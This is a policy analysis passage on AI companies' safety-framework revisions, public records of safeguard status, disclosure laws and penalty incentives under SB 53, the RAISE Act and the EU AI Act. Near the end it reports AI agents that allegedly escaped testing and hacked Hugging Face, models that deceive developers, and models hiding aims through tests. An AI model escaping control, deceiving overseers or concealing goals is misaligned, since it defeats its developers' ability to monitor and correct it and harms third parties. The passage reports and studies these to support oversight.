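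The evidence on Google DeepMind is more limited. Its 2025 framework allowed for comparisons with competitors, which could justify a release that would not be justified by its absolute level of risk. Another edit made a threshold harder to apply. The older text described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while the newer text refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but this one no longer included a number or dates.

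Meta's revision weakened some commitments and strengthened others. The passage on critical risks in Meta (2025) included a promise to stop development, which is missing from the matching passage in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. But the new introduction still makes development conditional on safeguards that Meta has defined, implemented and validated. Meta also lowered the threshold for taking action from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which more models could do. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the result "more rigorous". That fairly describes some of the 57 added commitments, but it does not disclose that "stop development" was removed from the introduction.

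### The argument over Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave the fullest defence of revising its commitments when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. It argued that tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic chose not to define its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

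Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if a careful company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

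The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index called the companies' changes a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its own. The institute isn't a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But their complaint doesn't depend on those views. A promise to pause is tested only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic rewrote its promise as its models approached the levels where it might have had to keep it. Anthropic presents this timing as a virtue because it changed the policy openly before reaching those levels instead of breaking it afterwards.

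Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the old policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet its own ASL-3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. Chris Painter of METR was more sympathetic. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

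Anthropic's case for rewriting its commitments is stronger for the safeguards than for the pause. One company may be unable to build defences against the world's best-funded hackers, but it can always stop training, even if it can't make everyone else stop. Whether the promise to pause was worth keeping therefore depends on how rivals and governments would have responded to a pause, which nobody knows. Replacing a promise the company no longer intended to keep was more honest than leaving it in place, but it also removed an obligation that outsiders could have held the company to.

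### Why a list of changes is more useful than a justification

Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count. In it, the company disclosed the main change, a loosening of its unilateral commitments, and gave its reasons. But it clearly identified only 28 of the revision's 86 material changes. For example, it didn't mention that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its plans for security audits to a separate compliance document, in much less detail.

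Even a long, sincere and persuasive justification can leave the reader unable to name what changed. A list that gives the old rule, the new rule and the direction of each change is easier to check, because a reader can compare it with the old and new texts and point out anything missing. California's SB 53 requires a justification when a large developer materially changes its framework, but not a list of this kind. Zhu proposes making such a list compulsory.

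The statistical evidence that lists work better is weak. The strict rate was 61% for revisions explained in a list and 70% for those explained in prose, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations with more separate items tended to omit less, while length made little difference. But once Zhu adjusted for the number of changes each explanation had to cover, the link with the number of items nearly disappeared. Microsoft published a list and still had the worst rate of all, because the list had six items for 21 material changes. A list helps only if it covers commitments individually.

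Redlines show every edit, but readers have to work out which ones matter. The redline for version 3.1 marked 15 passages, only nine of which contributed to the five material changes. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions in the period Zhu covers, but not for version 3.0, the largest. That version was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been hard to read and a detailed list of changes would have been especially useful.

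Readers also need the old text to check a list of changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog that describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the entries from the current site. Companies sometimes replace a document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. In March 2025, however, Meta deleted "match or" from a passage that had applied its framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and left the version number at 1.1. The framework then no longer covered a model that only equalled the best available.

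Anthropic's July 2026 changelog for version 3.4 shows that a useful entry can be short. In one of its five items, Anthropic explains that at least 200 employees must now receive the unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

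## What a public record of implementation status would contain

A list of changes shows readers what a company now promises, but they also need to know which promised controls are in place. Many organisations already keep records of this for their auditors or government customers, but the public sees very little of them.

### Records that already exist

ISO 27001's Statement of Applicability is the simplest record of implementation status. An organisation has to list every control it considers necessary, explain why it needs each one, state whether it has implemented it, and justify the controls it leaves out. The standard doesn't prescribe wording for the implementation status, but lmodel's *ImplementationStatus*, an unofficial data model of the standard, offers five options: not started, planned, in progress, implemented and not applicable. The auditor reads the statement, but the organisation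 decides who else can read it, and customers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

US federal agencies describe the controls on each of their systems in a system security plan. NIST publishes a machine-readable format for these plans, with five standard values for the status of a control:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Implemented | The control is fully in place |
| Partial | The control is partly in place |
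| Planned | There is a plan to put it in place, which the remarks explain |
| Alternative | A different measure does the job, which the remarks explain |
| Not applicable | The control does not apply to this system, for reasons the remarks give |

Fixed values make it harder to give a vague answer. Hamilton would have had to enter its unfinished two-factor login as "partial" on this form. But none of the five values describes a control that is absent and not planned, so an organisation has to invent one for that case. The status also has no date. The format records only when someone last saved the whole document, so a file dated yesterday can include a control that nobody has looked at for three years.

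Agencies track missing safeguards in a separate document, the plan of action and milestones, which gives the steps for dealing with each weakness and a completion date. The officials who decide whether a system may operate can see both documents, but the public normally sees neither.

FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, is replacing much of this paperwork with automated evidence. Under rules FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, a provider must report how it has implemented each relevant requirement, how it validates that the measure works and how an assessor judged it. The provider must have verified all this within the seven days before it applies. In all but the lowest of the four certification classes, an independent assessor must also have finished an assessment within the previous three months.

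On the programme's newer path, 20x, a provider in the highest class needs at least four automated checks for each security indicator, and a provider in the class below needs at least two. The checks are recommended in the second-lowest class and optional in the lowest. The older path relies on written descriptions and point-in-time assessments. GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork* expects existing certifications on that path to end by the end of 2028.

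Automated checks suit controls that depend on a setting. A program can test every hour whether each account requires a second factor, but it won't find a server missing from the inventory, and it can't detect whether a manager reads access requests before approving them. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written for the pilot phase, required providers to complete a check at least every three months for resources that a machine can't check. It also required them to include the assessor's results unmodified.

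Under FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026), agencies and other parties that need the detailed data get it through an online portal, along with snapshots of earlier versions. A provider that refuses an agency access must notify FedRAMP within five business days. For everyone else, the provider must publish 16 items, including its current assessor, the date of its next report and a list of the services covered. The list must be complete enough for customers to work out what the assessment excludes without asking, which most certificates don't allow.

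None of the 16 items gives the status of a control. Since July 2026, however, FedRAMP has had an "In Remediation" status for its public marketplace and a marker for services with a corrective action plan. A buyer can therefore learn that a service has a problem, but not what the problem is.

### The nine fields

A public record could take its control-by-control list from ISO 27001, its fixed statuses and target dates from the federal plans, and its named assessor and old versions from FedRAMP. For each control it would need nine fields:

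| Field | What the company enters | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | One sentence that a test could contradict | Promises of "appropriate safeguards" |
| Scope | The systems, people and models that the claim covers | A subsidiary's portal that the parent's policy never reached |
| Status | In place, partly in place, planned, absent or not applicable | Unfinished work that passes for finished work |
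| Date | The day on which the status was true | A score that stays in a database for years |
| Evidence | The kind of test and its result | A written policy offered as proof that staff follow it |
| Who checked it | The checker's name, who paid, and what the checker could see | A self-assessment that looks like an audit |
| Exceptions | Whatever the control leaves out, and when each exemption ends | An exemption that outlasts the administrator who granted it |
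| Target date | When the missing part will be in place | Promises that never fall due |
| Change since the last version | The old rule, the new rule and the direction of the change | A promise that disappears in a rewrite |

The scope should also state who is responsible for each control. NIST's format distinguishes controls that the provider operates from those it inherits from a supplier or leaves to the customer. A vendor that offers two-factor login but relies on customers to switch it on shouldn't list it simply as "in place".

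A company could abuse some of the statuses. "Planned" sounds better than "absent", so a company might label missing controls "planned" indefinitely. The record can prevent this by changing any planned control to "absent" once its target date passes. "Not applicable" should require a reason, as it does in NIST's format. A company that uses an alternative measure should rewrite the claim to describe that measure, so that readers can judge it.

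These fields would let an outsider calculate the bounds on missing safeguards with much less searching. If only the company says a control is in place, its status would still count as unknown, because entering a self-assessment in a structured record doesn't make it more accurate.

### One commitment, written two ways

Suppose an invented AI company, Larkmoor, has promised to restrict access to its model weights. It could fill in the same nine fields in either of these ways:

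| Field | Vague entry | Entry that could be shown false |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | We limit access to model weights to authorised staff | Nobody can read or copy weights until a second employee approves a request for that task. Access ends within eight hours |
| Scope | Our most advanced models | Every copy, including backups, of each model that Larkmoor sells or uses internally, on its own and rented servers |
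| Status | Implemented | Partly in place |
| Date | 2026 | November 30, 2026 |
| Evidence | Strict internal policies | A program compares permissions with approved requests every day. In November it found no mismatches outside the exception below |
| Who checked it | Reviewed regularly | An outside firm, named in the entry and paid by Larkmoor. It inspected permissions from November 16 to 20 and chose which servers to test |
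| Exceptions | None stated | 14 researchers have permanent access to weights on one computing cluster |
| Target date | Ongoing | January 31, 2027 |
| Change since the last version | Wording clarified | The August version covered only models on sale and set a target of October 31. The scope is now wider and the deadline three months later |

The vague entry is almost impossible to prove wrong. If an employee sold the weights to a rival, Larkmoor could reply that the employee had been authorised. Larkmoor decides who is authorised, so the claim would be true even if it authorised its entire staff.

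Many people could contradict the second entry. An engineer with permanent access on a different cluster would know it was false, and the outside firm could object if Larkmoor had misdescribed its inspection. On February 1, anyone could check whether Larkmoor still listed the exception.

In FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), the wording makes some indicators easier to check than others. One asks for measures to ensure that each user or device "can only access the resources they need", but doesn't specify who needs what. Another requires "just-in-time" authorization, which gives people access when a task calls for it instead of permanently. The second is much easier to check because a tester can look for permanent permissions. An earlier version required providers to write "clear pass/fail criteria" for each indicator, which would make the first easier to check.

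The better entry makes Larkmoor look worse than a competitor that wrote "implemented". A buyer might well choose the competitor, so a company has little reason to be the first to fill in the form honestly. A common format would help because a competitor's empty fields would stand out, but false entries would also need a penalty.

Even a true and precise entry in the record doesn't prove that the control is effective. For example, if a second employee must approve each request for permissions, that employee might approve every request without reading it, and a daily comparison of permissions with approvals would not detect this.

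### What AI rules ask companies to report

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. Each report describes the risks the company found, the measures it took and its reasons for going ahead. The code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the full documents can stay between the company and the regulator. Companies will also meet most requirements of the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, through internal and confidential documents, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

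The AI Office should therefore learn what a company claims, which model the claim covers and much of the evidence for it. But the code does not require companies to give every control a fixed status or to list each exemption with its end date. A reader who has only a summary may not learn which measures are working and which are not yet in place.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and justify material changes, so the record's exact claim and part of its change field are already public. Developers must also report serious incidents. The law doesn't require a status for each control, so a reader still can't tell whether a developer has finished putting its framework into practice. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party's determination on safety, but it never became law.

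Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a company can satisfy the letter of such rules through self-attestation and documents while outsiders remain unable to check the underlying claims. For seven sets of AI rules and principles, including the EU's and California's, they compared the model access that the accepted evidence implicitly assumes with the access independent evaluators routinely get. In all seven, the two differed for at least one kind of claim. They thought better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's rules on systemic risk, but that evaluators lacked the necessary access altogether for California's SB 53.

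Seth and Sankarapu based these ratings on their own reading of the rules and deliberately left out one-off arrangements, such as METR's confidential review of Anthropic's evidence. Their point about claims that a model *lacks* something, such as a hidden aim, is stronger. A model that conceals an aim throughout its tests produces the same results as one that never had it. A record of implementation status works for controls, such as who can copy a file, but it can't solve this problem. If a company entered "no hidden aims: in place", nobody could confirm the claim by testing the model's behaviour.

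### Whether a duty to publish makes companies publish

New York City has already tried a disclosure rule for AI. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or rank people for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates that the software is being used.

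In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for these documents in October and November 2023. They covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each, about as long as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then verified what the students had found:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
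| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do this, and two companies could use identical software while only one of them needs an audit. An employer without a public report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might have paid for an audit and kept the results private. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

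When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The replies also turned up two more audit reports, so some of the missing documents were just hard to find. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. The low rates may not hold for other employers, but it would still be hard to tell why an employer had not posted a document.

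The reports that employers did post were suspiciously favourable. The auditors calculated an impact ratio for each group of candidates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

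Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low impact ratio, but publishing one could help somebody sue the employer for discrimination. Employers with poor results therefore have a good reason not to publish them, and the published reports probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. A voluntary record of AI safeguards would have the same bias.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let auditors decide how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Two reports in the same format could therefore rest on quite different amounts of work, so a status record should include what the checker could see.

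The city didn't make up for these weaknesses through enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but both teams were looking at the same public documents, so publication alone was not enough. The department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

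The department relied mainly on complaints, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that it received very few. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

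A record of AI safeguards could require an entry from every company above a certain size, even if the entry is "not applicable" with a reason. An employer that now says nothing would have to state that it doesn't use a covered tool, and an employee or a vendor could contradict it. The entries should also be in one place. New York has no central collection of audit reports, and students who failed to find a report had clicked through 19 pages on average.

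The EU's rule on disclosing training data also produced few disclosures at first. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, using a six-page official template. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found five such summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then.

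That count predates enforcement, which the AI Office was due to begin on August 2, 2026. Companies also have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. The count therefore shows how little companies published when they faced no penalty, and it may well understate how many summaries exist now.

Publishing more summaries wouldn't necessarily inform the public better. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that data disclosure rules fail in three ways: they ask for information that doesn't serve their stated purpose, nobody makes sure that companies disclose accurately, and the disclosures don't change what companies do. Accuracy is especially hard to check for training data. A model can memorise a book without reproducing it, so an outsider can't establish by querying the finished model that the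 book was left out of its training. The paper suggests that data workers or vendors who know a summary is false may have to prompt the check. Access to model weights is easier to check, because an inspector who is allowed into the system can look at the permissions.

### Whether publishing gaps helps attackers

A thief can learn from Larkmoor's better entry that one cluster has weaker protection until the end of January. This risk is a serious objection to publishing the whole record, but it applies to only some fields. The exact claim, the date and the name of the checker would seldom help anyone break in. Most of the danger comes from publishing the exceptions, the target dates and the details of the evidence.

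Companies can describe even those fields without giving much away. FedRAMP advises providers to write that they keep backup login credentials in a safe with a certain rating, in a secure location with limited access, but not to name the model of the safe or mention that it is in the chief executive's office. FedRAMP adds that this advice is "not a license to exclude accurate risk information", and that a secure provider should expect the confidential data to leak at some point. However, these rules cover data that providers share with agencies, and FedRAMP's own public list omits the status of controls. Its example therefore supports careful wording more than publishing every gap.

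One way to protect the sensitive fields is to restrict who can read them. Larkmoor could publish that it has one exception and share the details only with regulators and its largest customers. The public would then depend on people who may not be free to speak, and a customer might stay silent to keep a discount. FedRAMP's requirement to report refusals helps because a provider can't quietly turn away the agencies most likely to object.

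Larkmoor could instead publish only totals, for example that 17 of its 20 controls are in place and three are not. Totals hide which controls are missing and make a false statement harder to expose. If a company admits to *k* missing controls, an outsider has to prove that at least *k* + 1 are missing to show that the total is wrong. An engineer who knows of one missing control could immediately contradict a control-by-control record that lists it as in place, but would need to find three more to contradict Larkmoor's total. Totals also let a company offset an important missing control with several minor ones that are in place.

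Delayed publication keeps the detail but makes it less useful to attackers. Larkmoor could describe the exception after fixing it, or after six months at the latest. Without that limit, a company could keep a gap secret indefinitely by never fixing it. During the delay, customers would rely on the weaker control, and Larkmoor might be tempted to improve the entry before releasing it. To make such edits detectable, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the full record on the day it wrote the record. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single word of the file produces a different string. Once the record was released, anyone could use the hash to check that Larkmoor hadn't edited it, but not that it was true to begin with.

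In a confidential review, an outsider reads everything and publishes a conclusion. This keeps the most information secret, and it can show that the withheld evidence is weaker than the public evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic did. But readers can't repeat the reviewer's work, and if the company chooses and pays the reviewer, the review has the same conflict of interest as an ordinary audit. The reviewer should at least publish what it asked to see, what the company refused to show it and whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's mind.

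Larkmoor could combine several of these. Its public entry might state that fewer than 20 people have permanent access on one internal system, that a named reviewer has seen the details, and that the exception ends by January 31. A thief would learn little from this that they couldn't guess, and the company would still be committing to a number and a date.

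## What it costs to declare a safeguard that is not in place

When the fictional company Larkmoor filled in its status record honestly, it looked worse than a competitor that simply wrote "implemented". A real company in Larkmoor's position will ask what it would risk by writing "implemented" too.

### Fixing, disclosing or hiding a gap

Suppose an organisation has declared a control and then discovers that the control is missing. It can fix the gap at cost *c*. It can disclose the gap and accept a loss *d*, mainly from customers who go elsewhere. Or it can hide the gap, which costs nothing unless somebody exposes it. If *p* is the chance of exposure and *F* is everything the organisation would then lose, including fines, legal fees and lost business, hiding has an expected cost of *pF*. The organisation gains by hiding when

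pF < c and pF < d

With *p* = 10% and *F* = $1 million, hiding costs $100,000 on average. An organisation that cares only about money will then hide any gap that would cost more than $100,000 to fix and more than $100,000 to disclose. If fixing costs $5 million, hiding remains cheaper than fixing until *F* reaches

$5 million ÷ 0.10 = $50 million

Raising the chance of exposure has the same effect as raising the penalty. At *p* = 50%, an *F* of $10 million is enough.

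A penalty can stop an organisation from hiding a gap without making it install the control. Suppose fixing the gap still costs $5 million but disclosing it costs only $2 million. Once *F* is above $20 million, disclosure is the cheapest option, so the organisation admits the gap and leaves it open. That is still an improvement, because customers can protect themselves or leave.

The model leaves out the damage from an attack, which the organisation suffers whether it hides or admits the gap. Including that damage makes fixing the gap more attractive than the formula implies. The model also assumes that managers know *p*, but they can only guess it, because nobody can count the gaps that were never discovered.

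### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act can make *F* large for companies that sell to the US government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so managers can't protect themselves by avoiding the evidence. But the falsehood must be material, meaning roughly that it would have mattered to the government's decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. A department that tolerates missing controls therefore weakens its own future cases.

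The Act also raises *p*, because people with inside evidence can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. MORSECORP's former head of security received 18.5% of its settlement. In 2025 a research corporation affiliated with Georgia Tech agreed to pay $875,000 to settle a case brought by two former members of the university's cybersecurity team. The government alleged, among other things, that the university had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" environment that did not correspond to any system holding protected defence information.

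Whether these sums are large enough depends on the size of the contract. The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance costs a small defence contractor about $388,600 if it can assess itself. Compared with a settlement of $4.6 million, like MORSECORP's, complying is cheaper than hiding if the chance of exposure is above about 8%. Compared with LOGZONE's $507,144, it is cheaper only if that chance is above about 77%. The government's loss grows with the value of the contract, while much of the cost of compliance does not, so the Act gives the smallest contractors the weakest incentive to comply. (These figures leave out legal fees and lost contracts, which would lower both percentages.)

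The False Claims Act covers only claims for federal money. An AI company could break every promise in its safety framework without violating the Act, unless it had repeated one of those promises to obtain a government contract or payment.

### Investors, insurers and consumers

A false account of a company's security can also defraud its investors. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had used the company's network-management software to break into government agencies and companies. SolarWinds had a "security statement" on its website that described strong passwords and limits on employees' access to its systems. As part of its case, the SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown knew the company's practices did not match this description.

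In July 2024 federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the security statement go ahead. He rejected claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their praise of the company's security was too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, so no court decided whether the security statement was false. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

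A company could reasonably conclude that the SEC has become less likely to sue it for hiding a gap in its safeguards, but its shareholders could still sue. In 2022, SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder class action.

Insurers have a more direct reason to look for missing controls, because finding one can free them from paying any of a claim. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used two-factor login for administrators' access, but Travelers alleged that only its firewall had this protection. Within two months, the company agreed to give up the policy.

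An insurer can also refuse to pay without accusing anyone of lying if the policy excludes losses that a missing control made possible. The city of Hamilton had to pay its full C$18.3 million bill itself because it had not finished implementing two-factor login.

Here *p* is close to the chance of a serious attack, because the insurer will probably examine the system afterwards even if no whistleblower or prosecutor comes forward. But the penalty comes after the damage, and if the organisation then can't pay its debts, the people whose data it lost may not be compensated.

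Consumer-protection law covers promises to the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers about its security while lacking basic measures, including two-factor login. Under a settlement that became final in 2025, GoDaddy has to run a proper security programme and have an outsider assess it, but it paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It can fine a company that breaks an earlier order, as in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. For a company with no such order against it, the main consequence of an FTC case is therefore supervision.

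### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 addresses the gap between what AI companies declare and what they do. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using a very large amount of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as how it secures unreleased model weights and manages risks from using its own models internally.

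The law also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it has implemented its framework or is complying with it, about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

That exception does not cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that it honestly believed its narrower reading of the clause was correct. That belief might excuse an inaccurate statement about compliance, but if a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would still have failed to follow its framework.

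A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains. A weaker rule could therefore take effect up to a month before the public learns of it. The law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so a company can lawfully withdraw a promise by giving a reason.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations it lists are failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident and failing to comply with one's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

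The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. If a missing safeguard would cost $5 million to install, the company would save money by paying that penalty, even if exposure were certain. At a 10% chance of exposure, the attorney general would need to establish 50 violations, each with the maximum penalty, for the expected penalty to equal the cost of installation.

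That might be possible, because the section doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that releases a model without a required test could have committed one violation, or one for every day the model was on sale. How a court counts violations can matter more than the cap on the penalty for each one. California's older Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 a state appeals court approved $302 million in penalties under that law and a similar one on false advertising, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

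Losing business may be a bigger threat than the fine. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, mentions the risk of losing public goodwill. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might well avoid one that a court had found in breach of its own safety rules. No one knows how many customers would do this, because no court has made such a finding.

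SB 53 is meant to make exposure more likely by protecting whistleblowers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees if they win. But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

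An engineer who happens to notice that too many people can copy the model weights might not qualify for protection under the law's definition. California's general whistleblower law may still protect that engineer, since it covers employees who report a violation of any state statute to the authorities. But working out which law applies is a lot to ask of someone about to risk their job.

### SB 53 in its first year

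The law took effect on January 1, 2026. By early December, California had apparently not obtained any penalties under it. The attorney general's office never confirmed that it was looking into the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the law did not fit the most serious incident of the year.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico's reporting as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A separate category, with its own conditions, covers models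 that deceive their developers. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore attack another company for more than two days without their developer having to report it.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The request deserves some credit, but OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, and a new rule would also bind its competitors.

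A company must comply with its own framework whether or not anyone is injured. If a court found that OpenAI's prototype had reached the "Critical" level and that OpenAI had not followed the corresponding clause, OpenAI could be in violation whether or not the attack was reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta has not announced such a claim.

Attorney General Bonta has used older powers instead. In late September, he announced a subpoena of OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16 (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and does not mention SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *Complaint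 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

The accusations nevertheless closely resemble what SB 53 forbids. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

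The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even an official who can demand documents can struggle to expose a gap.

Private groups can't seek SB 53 penalties, but they can ask a court to stop unfair business practices. Four advocacy groups did this on November 12 in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups want an injunction, a court order that would change what the companies do. Unlike a $1 million fine, an injunction could force a company to install a safeguard at cost *c*.

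### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's fines

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to safety frameworks from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The amendments also adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek the penalties, and the Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those powers could matter more than the fines, because the department could make the duties more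 specific without a new law.

From August 2, 2026, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaches its duties under the EU AI Act, gives the Commission false or misleading information, or refuses it access to a model. Breaking a promise in one's own framework is not automatically an offence, but the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission considers commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine.

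For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for this company | Expected cost at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $600 million | $60 million |

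Only the European maximum is large enough that this company would spend $5 million on a missing safeguard to avoid a single fine, even if the chance of paying the full amount were slightly below 1%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the Commission must first learn of the gap. Customers and rivals are less likely to notice a contradiction and point it out, because the company may share its full framework and model reports only with the regulator.

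### Whether admitting a weakness has paid

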